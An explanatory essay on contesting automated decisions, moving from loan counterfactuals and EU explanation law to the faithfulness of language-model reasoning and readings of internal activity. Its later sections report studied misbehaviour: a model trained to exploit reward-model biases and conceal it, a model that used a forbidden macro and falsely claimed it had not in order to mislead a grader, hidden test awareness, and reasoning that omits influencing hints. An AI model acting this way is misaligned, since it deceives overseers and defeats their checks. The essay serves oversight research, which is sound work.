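$$x_c=\arg\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat r(x')\le 0.12$$

The double bars stand for a distance between two files. Of all the altered files that would get the loan, the software picks the one closest to the real file.

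In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) used a simple search for counterfactuals on a public set of German credit records. They tried every change to a single feature, using values that occur in the data, and kept the nearest one that changed the decision. When many features may change together, there are too many combinations to try, so most software uses approximate methods that find a close counterfactual, which may not be the closest.

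For the applicant whose postcode raised the risk to 19 percent, suppose the software divides each change by the amount that feature typically varies (€20,000 for income and five years for time in the job) and counts any change of postcode as 1. It can then add up these scaled changes or use them to calculate the straight-line distance.

| Change to the file | New risk | Added up | Straight line |
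|---|---|---|---|
| €12,000 more income | 11% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| €6,000 more income and two more years in the job | 12% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Four more years in the job | 11% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A different postcode | 8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All four counterfactuals are true of the same refusal. Higher income is the smallest change when the changes are added up, while the combination is smallest by straight-line distance. A new postcode is smallest by neither measure, although the postcode is the main reason for the high score. If a developer had counted a new postcode as 0.4, it would have been the smallest change by both measures. The data don't determine that number, and the applicant never sees it.

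### Getting the next loan and disputing this one

A counterfactual can serve two purposes. One is recourse, where a loan applicant accepts a refusal and wants to know how to get a different decision next time. The other is contestability, the possibility of challenging the decision as wrong and having it reversed. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, in recourse the applicant becomes someone who will repay and the decision changes accordingly, while contestability applies when the applicant would have repaid all along and only the decision has to change.

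Recourse is harder than the table suggests, because features affect one another. An applicant who changes jobs to earn €12,000 more starts again at zero years in the job, so the new application may also be rejected. Some researchers therefore model how one feature causes changes in another, and look for the easiest action that would lead to approval instead of the nearest file that would be approved.

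Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the two purposes also need different features. Useful advice mentions things people can change, so software built to give it will leave out traits such as age, sex or race, which are often the subject of complaints. Recourse also assumes that the lender and applicant are cooperating, whereas a lender facing a complaint may have reasons to hide its errors.

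### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the lender's own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't see the future, so it accepts anyone whose risk is low enough. It can't see the true risk either, so it relies on a model and on the data it holds. That leaves three decisions, which may differ:

- The *normatively correct* decision is to lend if this applicant would in fact repay.
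- The *epistemically correct* decision is to lend if at most 12 percent of people with the applicant's true features default.
- The *actual* decision is to lend if the model computes a risk of at most 12 percent from the recorded features.

"Normative" here refers to the lender's own aims, whether or not they are morally good. If a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, but whose features carry a true 15 percent risk of default, the refusal is epistemically correct but normatively wrong. Any lender that uses a threshold accepts some refusals like this.

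From these definitions they derive four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | What is true of a refusal |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid. |
| Epistemic contestability | The true risk for people with the applicant's features is 12 percent or less. |
| Somewhere contestability | The model's decision is epistemically wrong for the applicant or for someone very similar. |
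| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's risk figure is off for the applicant or for someone very similar, whether or not that affects a decision. |

Only the top two levels mean that the lender made the wrong decision about this applicant. The bottom two can apply even when the refusal was correct, and most models have an error somewhere.

### Why a strange explanation does not overturn a refusal

People notice errors by comparing an explanation with rules of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three such rules and accept that each is sound in the case at hand, but argue that the comparison still gets an applicant only to the bottom two levels.

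One rule is that very similar applicants should get the same decision. In the German records, a rejected applicant had asked for a loan of 1,344 and would have been approved for 1,382. Under this rule, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the example doesn't show whether it is the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382. The example is also extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues picked the closest counterfactual among all rejected applicants, and their model was an overfitted decision tree that classified 68 percent of test cases correctly, compared with about 70 percent if everyone had been approved.

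Another rule is that some features should push the risk in only one direction. LIME fits a simple model around one case. If that simple model closely matches the lender's model and gives a feature a weight with the wrong sign, some of the lender's estimates near that case must be wrong, but the decisions there can still all be right. Suppose applicants have a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, their true chance of repaying equals *x*, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. The lender's model estimates the chance as 2*x* up to the midpoint and 2 − 2*x* beyond it. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME correctly shows that the estimate falls as *x* rises, although the true chance rises. The lender is still right to approve this applicant and everyone else between 0.5 and 0.7, because their true and estimated chances are both above 0.5.

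The same model shows how a counterfactual can go wrong. It refuses an applicant at 0.2 and approves one at 0.26. The approval is the error, because only about a quarter of people at 0.26 repay.

Under the third rule, certain facts are enough to justify a decision. For instance, people with large savings should get the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, which finds a condition under which the model's decision stays the same in nearly all similar cases. An example is refusing applicants who have been in their job for less than two years and recently missed a payment. If the condition and the rule overlap enough, the model must be deciding some nearby case wrongly, here by refusing someone with large savings.

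This part of the argument is weaker. If the rule is sound and the applicant does have large savings, the refusal itself is wrong, which puts it on the second-highest level. The counterexample avoids this only because its applicant falls outside the rule. But that doesn't defend Anchors, because the objection rests entirely on the rule, and the applicant could have raised it without any explanation of the model.

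### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence that should move a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards.

**Equally good models that disagree.** Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, down to the random numbers used in training. If they repeat the process with other choices, they get models that are about as accurate but sometimes disagree about a particular person. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 62 refuse the applicant while 38 approve. One of the two decisions is correct, so at least 38 of the models are wrong about this applicant. In general, for a model drawn at random from the same process,

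$$P(\text{wrong})\ \ge\ \min\{P(\text{approve}),\,P(\text{refuse})\}$$

This applies to the lender's own decision too, unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it deployed. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report the figure to each applicant. But the figure is only evidence of a risk of error, and they don't specify a level at which the lender should reverse a refusal. In the example, most of the models still refuse the application.

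A low figure isn't reassuring either. Nearly all the models would probably refuse the applicant because of the postcode, since they would all have learned from the same defaults in that district.

The refusal might be based on wrong input data, such as missed payments in the lender's file that were actually another person's with the same name. If the model computes a risk of 9 percent without them, the lender has to reverse the refusal or doubt its own model. To discover such an error and its effect, the applicant needs to see the file and learn what the model computes from a corrected version. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access.

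A counterfactual reveals an error in a person's recorded data only by luck. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses a woman named Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. She would notice the error only if the counterfactual happened to name a ratio that she already meets. The bank could more easily show her the record and ask whether it is right.

A loan applicant may have paid rent on time for ten years in a district where many others defaulted, but the model has no feature for this. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if a lender that considered it would decide differently. They appeal to the principle that people should judge on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that extra features never increase an ideal model's expected number of wrong decisions.

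The proof works for a threshold of one half, but it can fail for the lender's threshold of 12 percent. Suppose 90 percent of a group would repay. Their 10 percent risk is below the threshold, so the lender approves them all and is wrong about 10 in 100. A new fact then splits the group in half. Everyone in the first half would repay, but only 80 percent of the second half would. The lender now refuses the second half and is wrong about the 40 in 100 applicants who were refused but would have repaid. The lender may still be better off, since a 12 percent threshold makes sense if a default costs about seven times as much as turning away a good customer. So the lender has a reason to look at new evidence, but doing so may not reduce wrong refusals for applicants as a group.

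No model can determine how much ten years of paying rent should lower this applicant's risk, so the applicant has to persuade a person, presumably the loan officer. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They accept that their proposals would cost lenders money and might expose trade secrets, but respond that if an organisation cannot support people who contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate those decisions.

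### Counterfactuals that the applicant chooses

By the standards of Freiesleben and colleagues, a loan refusal that depends on the applicant's postcode is correct if people in that district do default more often. They deliberately leave moral objections to others.

Huang and Grote include such objections. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision. This lower standard explains much of the difference between the two papers. The applicant who would have been approved for a slightly larger loan has not proved the refusal wrong, but could reasonably ask for a review.

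On this account, a rejected applicant has a case if they would have got the loan with the same file but a different race. This holds even if race was not the main reason and smaller changes would also have got them the loan. A counterfactual that changes the postcode is less clear-cut, because a postcode can be a legitimate predictor or a stand-in for race.

It can be hard to get the counterfactual that would show a decision was wrong. A lender that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can pick ones that don't reveal a problem. Testing suspect features one at a time isn't enough either, because a model might approve an applicant only if both race and sex were different. With five suspect features, there are 31 combinations to check.

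Huang and Grote therefore propose that applicants test their own counterfactuals on the model. They would allow several queries but cap the number, because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Since applicants may not know what to ask, Huang and Grote also suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge help them. Their example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. Someone in his position might not realise that the test mattered. Even after learning that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would need to show that his condition had no bearing on the job.

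This is close to what-if access, and the two proposals fit together well. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient, and according to the counterfactual, he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron. From the counterfactual, he can see that his thalassaemia is worth bringing up, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong. In the same way, an applicant who learns that another postcode would have lowered the risk to 8 percent knows to send in the rent records.

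### What the EU's top court asked for

Some refused applicants in the EU have a legal right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. When a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person may still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

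The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, calls this the court's first judgment to do so. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

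The court held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. The company must provide an explanation even if the system is complex. The main purpose of the explanation is to let her contest the decision effectively. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

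The CJEU also came close to endorsing counterfactuals. It said the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's non-binding press release on the ruling, repeats this but adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

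The lender's counterfactual, "with €12,000 more income, you would have got the loan", meets only some of these demands. It is concise, intelligible and accurate about the model. But it reveals only that the lender used income, not the postcode, and describes almost none of the procedure. It also gives the applicant nothing to contest. A single counterfactual chosen by the lender therefore seems inadequate. A list of the data used, with the effect of changing each important item, would come much closer to meeting the demands.

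The words "actually applied" are also the closest these laws come to a standard of faithfulness. CK could hardly have checked for herself whether an explanation met it. An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted her to receive a list of other scores calculated by the same rule to compare with her own, but under the ruling an authority or court may have to make that comparison.

The law supports some of the three kinds of evidence more than others. The opening words of Article 15(1) give people access to their data so that they can check it, and the right to express a view lets them raise overlooked facts. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation should also cover disagreement between equally good models, but the court did not discuss this.

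Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say, as the loan officer does. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system may ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A counterfactual on its own doesn't describe the system's role. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods for compliance with the Act by their faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A counterfactual could do well on faithfulness and simplicity and still omit the postcode.

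Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the consumer credit directive already does. Other areas of law therefore matter more to a refused borrower, but Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How should AI decisions be explained?*, remarked that these seemed underexplored while the AI Act received much discussion.

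### Reasons the lender would have to defend

Górski's more basic objection is that people who want to contest a decision need a justification, which a technical explanation doesn't give them. A judge has to give reasons that support the result, not a report of which neurons fired while deciding the case, and can't simply say that an expert reached the same conclusion. In Górski's view, a bank should likewise set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal. Górski also cites studies in which lawyers who saw the output of explanation methods were unsure how to interpret it. *An Uninterpretable Right* similarly argues that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning don't match.

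Górski is right that applicants need arguments they can answer. But a lender can write a plausible justification for almost any refusal after the fact, such as by citing this applicant's debt and leaving out the postcode. A justification is more useful if the applicant can test it on the model. If the lender says it refused the loan because of debt, the applicant should be able to ask for the predicted risk with the debt removed, and the lender needs a better reason if that risk only falls from 19 percent to 18.

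## Language models: written reasoning and readings of internal activity

A large language model can write out its reasons, so nobody has to compute them afterwards. Suppose the lender replaces its credit model with a language model that reads the applicant's whole file, including bank statements, letters and notes from branch staff. Before recommending a refusal, the model writes two pages about the applicant's debts and employment. The officer can follow the whole argument and may see no need for SHAP or a counterfactual.

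Researchers call this text the model's chain of thought. Models write it mainly because working in steps improves their answers, but designers also offer it to users to inspect. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) split mathematical reasoning into separate steps that users could check and correct. Users rated this format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning text, but their ratings can't show whether those steps produced the answer.

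### What would make the text an explanation

Written reasoning explains an answer if it helps to produce the answer and mentions what mattered.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token, so the reasoning it writes before an answer can influence that answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. Researchers check this by altering the reasoning and letting the model continue. If they insert a mistake and the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't get the answer from that part of the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

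Sometimes a model's reasoning visibly contradicts its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a maths problem on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept calculating the correct result, 24, but kept answering 48. They suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers to such problems from its training data.

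An omission is harder to notice. The lender's model might write correct reasoning about the applicant's debts and employment history but leave out a branch employee's note that the applicant "seemed evasive", even though the recommendation depends on that note.

### The hint test

To find omissions, researchers plant something that they know matters and look for it in the reasoning.

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
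2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The test comes from Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing material to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The material influenced the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave six kinds of hints to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had an effect, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an officer can't assume that two full pages of reasoning are complete.

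Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size.

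The result depended heavily on the kind of hint and the method of judging. Young tried a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to three other language models.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
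| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key attached to the question lists it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, results from the phrase search and the Claude judge differ by more than 40 points. The phrase search accepts any mention of the professor's belief, while the Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on it. Reasoning that mentions the professor but argues for C on other grounds could therefore be counted by the phrase search and rejected by the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, compared with 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A model's score is therefore hard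 to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

A model can also fail the test unfairly, because its answer may change by chance. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduce this risk in a related test by asking each question five times with the hint and five times without it, and dropping questions where fewer than four of the five answers agree.

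Which text the overseer sees also matters. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. If the lender shows its officers only a finished rationale, they will miss most of the acknowledgements.

### Influences that arrive with the documents

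A branch employee's note would reach the lender's model in a file rather than in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested a similar case on 15 open-weight models, including several of the largest from 2026. They gave each model a divisive question along with signs of someone's preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, as a plain summary or as raw emails, notes and browsing history.

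Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They then calculated

$$\text{unrecorded}=\text{followed}\times(1-\text{recorded})$$

where *followed* is the share of all answers that took the preferred side, and *recorded* is the share of those answers whose reasoning stated the decision. If 50 answers in 100 follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 30 of those 50, then 20 in 100 are unrecorded.

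All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from a user message with identical wording, and the share of unrecorded cases was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Difficulty reading the material doesn't seem to be the cause, since the 11 models that also took a reading test each identified the right side more than 80 percent of the time.

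Instructing the models to name the source of everything they used narrowed the difference between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models left out more when the preference was in the user's message. More reasoning effort reduced unrecorded cases in the GPT-OSS models but made little difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

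Gema and colleagues also had another language model look for answers that followed a preference. Given one answer that did and one that didn't, it would tell which was which about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning along with the conversation and the answer added less than two points. A weaker checker gained slightly more. The test used opinion questions, not loan files, but the result suggests that an officer who already has the file and the recommendation may learn little about hidden influences from the reasoning.

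### Reasoning that a hard task requires

Defenders of written reasoning have a good reply to the hint test, which is that a model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. But if a task needs twenty steps and the model can do only a few internally, it has to write down intermediate results, which an overseer can read. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that written reasoning can be very informative for overseers even if it doesn't perfectly record the computation.

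The evidence for this reply is encouraging but indirect. Young mentions a study by Feng and colleagues in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the study used only one kind of hint. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document of test results released with the model, Anthropic calls the model's written reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Neither finding isolates the effect of task difficulty, which would take an experiment that makes the problem harder while holding the influence constant.

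Even if the reply is right, it supports trusting only the reasoning that the model needs to write down. The model may need several lines to add up an applicant's monthly repayments, but it can be swayed by a postcode or the word "evasive" without writing anything. So the officer has more reason to trust the text as a record of the arithmetic than as a list of everything that influenced the recommendation.

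### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Some researchers study the numbers inside the model rather than the text it writes. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use. Nobody can read an activation directly, but several methods translate parts of it into terms people can understand.

A probe is the simplest way to read a model's internal activity. It takes an activation and returns a score for one property, such as whether the text is in Russian. Researchers collect activations from texts with and without the property and fit a weight for each number in the activation, much as LIME fits its small linear model. For an activation *h*, the score is *w* · *h* + *b*, where *w* holds the weights and *b* is a constant.

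A high score shows that the information is there. It doesn't show that the model uses it, and the lender's model could represent an applicant's district without letting it affect the recommendation. To check, researchers intervene while the model is running. They add a direction *v* that stands for the property to the activation,

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha v$$

and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. The number α sets the strength. A random direction of the same length serves as a control, since any large disturbance may change the output.

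Somebody has to think of a property before building a probe for it. Probes can also stop working when a model is trained further. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, continued to train small models and found that existing probes performed at near chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still in the activations, and a suitable conversion of the new activations restored the probes in all nine cases tested. A provider that updates its model would need to recalibrate its probes.

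A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It takes an activation and returns a short list of active "features", which in this context are directions inside the model and not facts about an applicant. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and approximates each activation as

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

with nearly all the amounts *a*ᵢ equal to zero. Training rewards a close approximation that uses few directions.

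Each direction, or feature, starts without a label. A person or a language model reads the passages in which the feature is most active and proposes one, such as "ends in 91". In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model marks which example passages match a proposed label. This is a reasonable check on when the feature is active, but it doesn't show what the feature does. To find that out, researchers turn the feature up or down, or estimate how strongly it pushes towards a particular output.

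Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such estimates on a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve a sum with a code tool that someone had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have assumed that the number came from the tool. Tracing the features showed that an "ends in 91" feature, active since the model read the question, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer beforehand and given it more weight than the tool's result.

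A dictionary has gaps, however. A concept that is rare in the autoencoder's training text may get no feature, and an overseer who reads the list won't know that anything is missing.

### Turning activity into sentences

Newer methods use a language model to read internal activity. An activation oracle takes an activation and a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and answers in words. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model, even though the secrets never appeared in its conversations. However, the wording of a question can influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded questions to their oracles, scores rose or fell by as much as ten points, and one oracle confidently invented an unrelated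 motive for a model's reply.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs. A second one, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards both for bringing ĥ close to *h*. The usual measure of success is

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

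where the bar marks the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each such reader normally serves one model, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a shared reader with small adapters for models of different families.

The readings look like thoughts partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on summaries in which Claude, given only a passage of text, imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They did this because the verbaliser produced nonsense without it, and they acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. A reading's plausible style is therefore no evidence that the reading is right.

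Editing a reading is a stronger test. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete whose first line ended in "grab it", which it usually rhymed with "rabbit". The reading of its internal activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the reading, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

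In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the reading and altered the activation to match, odd answers became much more common. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the change did more than push a specific word into the output. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

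### How far the sentences can be trusted

Readings often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, a reading might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text. An overseer wants claims about the model's own processing, but there are no known correct answers to check those against.

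More training doesn't seem to solve this. In Fraser-Taliente's experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased under the standard method, even as the readings became more useful for predicting what the model would do. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the readings became vague, but a short penalty phase at the end made them more accurate without much loss elsewhere.

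*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises a more basic problem, which is that a successful reconstruction does not show that the description is true. A wrong description can still contain enough information to pick out the activation. Similarly, people looking for "the doctor by the window" may all find the right person even if she is a nurse.

Dingeto tested a publicly released autoencoder by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2 percent of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference, although the readings as a whole reconstructed the activations well. Dingeto treats this figure as a lower bound because the test misses many claims that do matter. Rewording a reading hardly affected the reconstruction, while hiding its content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score mostly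 reflects the reading's gist. An overseer shouldn't take a high score as support for any particular sentence in the reading.

In small artificial models, Dingeto also found that verbalisers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which a false phrase reliably conveyed something true about the activation to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own autoencoders for such codes by paraphrasing the readings, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, which is evidence against such codes in those autoencoders.

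*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against sceptics' further suspicion that a reader merely rewrites the text around the token. In models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the word appeared in the readings at 14 to 27 percent of positions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B tasks in which a broken tool made the answer unobtainable, and kept the cases where the model invented one. Some readings at the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". Honest transcripts triggered a check for such phrases only about 1 percent of the time.

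Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group, native language or historical period. It usually did better with readings of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B with either. For questions like these, an overseer may learn more by giving the document to a stronger model than by reading a weaker model's activations.

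### From what is present to what made the difference

The officer wants to know whether the postcode caused the refusal, and a reading that mentions the postcode doesn't settle that. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether readings help answer such questions. They started from odd behaviour in ordinary use and edited the prompt to find its cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

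They then gave a second language model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the frequency by 15 points or less. The predictor worked either from the conversation alone or with help from a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for both models under study and for predictors from three companies.

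The tools did change individual predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped it. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they tried to tell from readings whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and better designs didn't raise it. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. That would seriously limit oversight, because most challenges to a decision depend on this information.

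Researchers can also use the results of such experiments as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models also improved on kinds of cases they had not been trained on. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly uses the results of a separate explanation procedure to train one model to explain another's activity.

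### Audits that used internal readings

Readings have done better in audits, where the task is to discover that something is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden objective. Those researchers had trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing it.

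An AI agent then had to find the root cause. In earlier work, success had depended on access to the model's training data. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without that access, because its readings described the odd behaviour as exploiting known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any set-up. Where agents could search only the early training documents, ordinary text search was enough and the readings added nothing. The readings also depended on which layer the researchers chose, and those from a later layer didn't mention reward models.

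Karvonen and colleagues note that results from tests with planted objectives can vary with how researchers planted them, and that success may not carry over to behaviour that arises on its own. Audits of models before release are therefore a useful addition. In its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) describes trying out activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and maps of how features influence an output.

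Natural language autoencoders helped to explain why early versions of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The readings referred to the other language long before the model wrote any of it, and sometimes before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. As with LIME and the newsgroup classifier, the readings raised a suspicion that people could confirm by looking at the data.

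Readings have also contained things missing from the written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added a line to its code claiming that it had used none. The readings described this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's text did not mention this. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also found signs of reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. The system card's favourable verdict on that model's written reasoning may be true in general but not cover such cases.

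Developers particularly want to know whether a model treats a safety test as a test, since it might behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took readings of the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens in each transcript from 16 sets of tests. In ten sets, the readings suggested awareness of a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. The readings suggested the same awareness in 4 percent of transcripts of real coding work. More realistic test prompts tended to lower these percentages. Nobody can check what a model actually believes, so the researchers use the percentages only to compare tests.

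In one test, the readings flagged fewer transcripts than the written text did because they covered only 50 tokens out of several thousand. Reading every token is rarely practical because each reading requires generating about 500 tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than around ten thousand tokens of a transcript, and a loan file with bank statements could easily exceed that.

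For now, these methods suit a provider's researchers more than a loan officer, because they require access to the model's activations, which a lender that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. But the lender can run the model several times with the branch employee's note in the file and several times without it. If removing the note changes the recommendation from refusal to approval, the officer knows that the note mattered, even if it never appeared in the model's reasoning.

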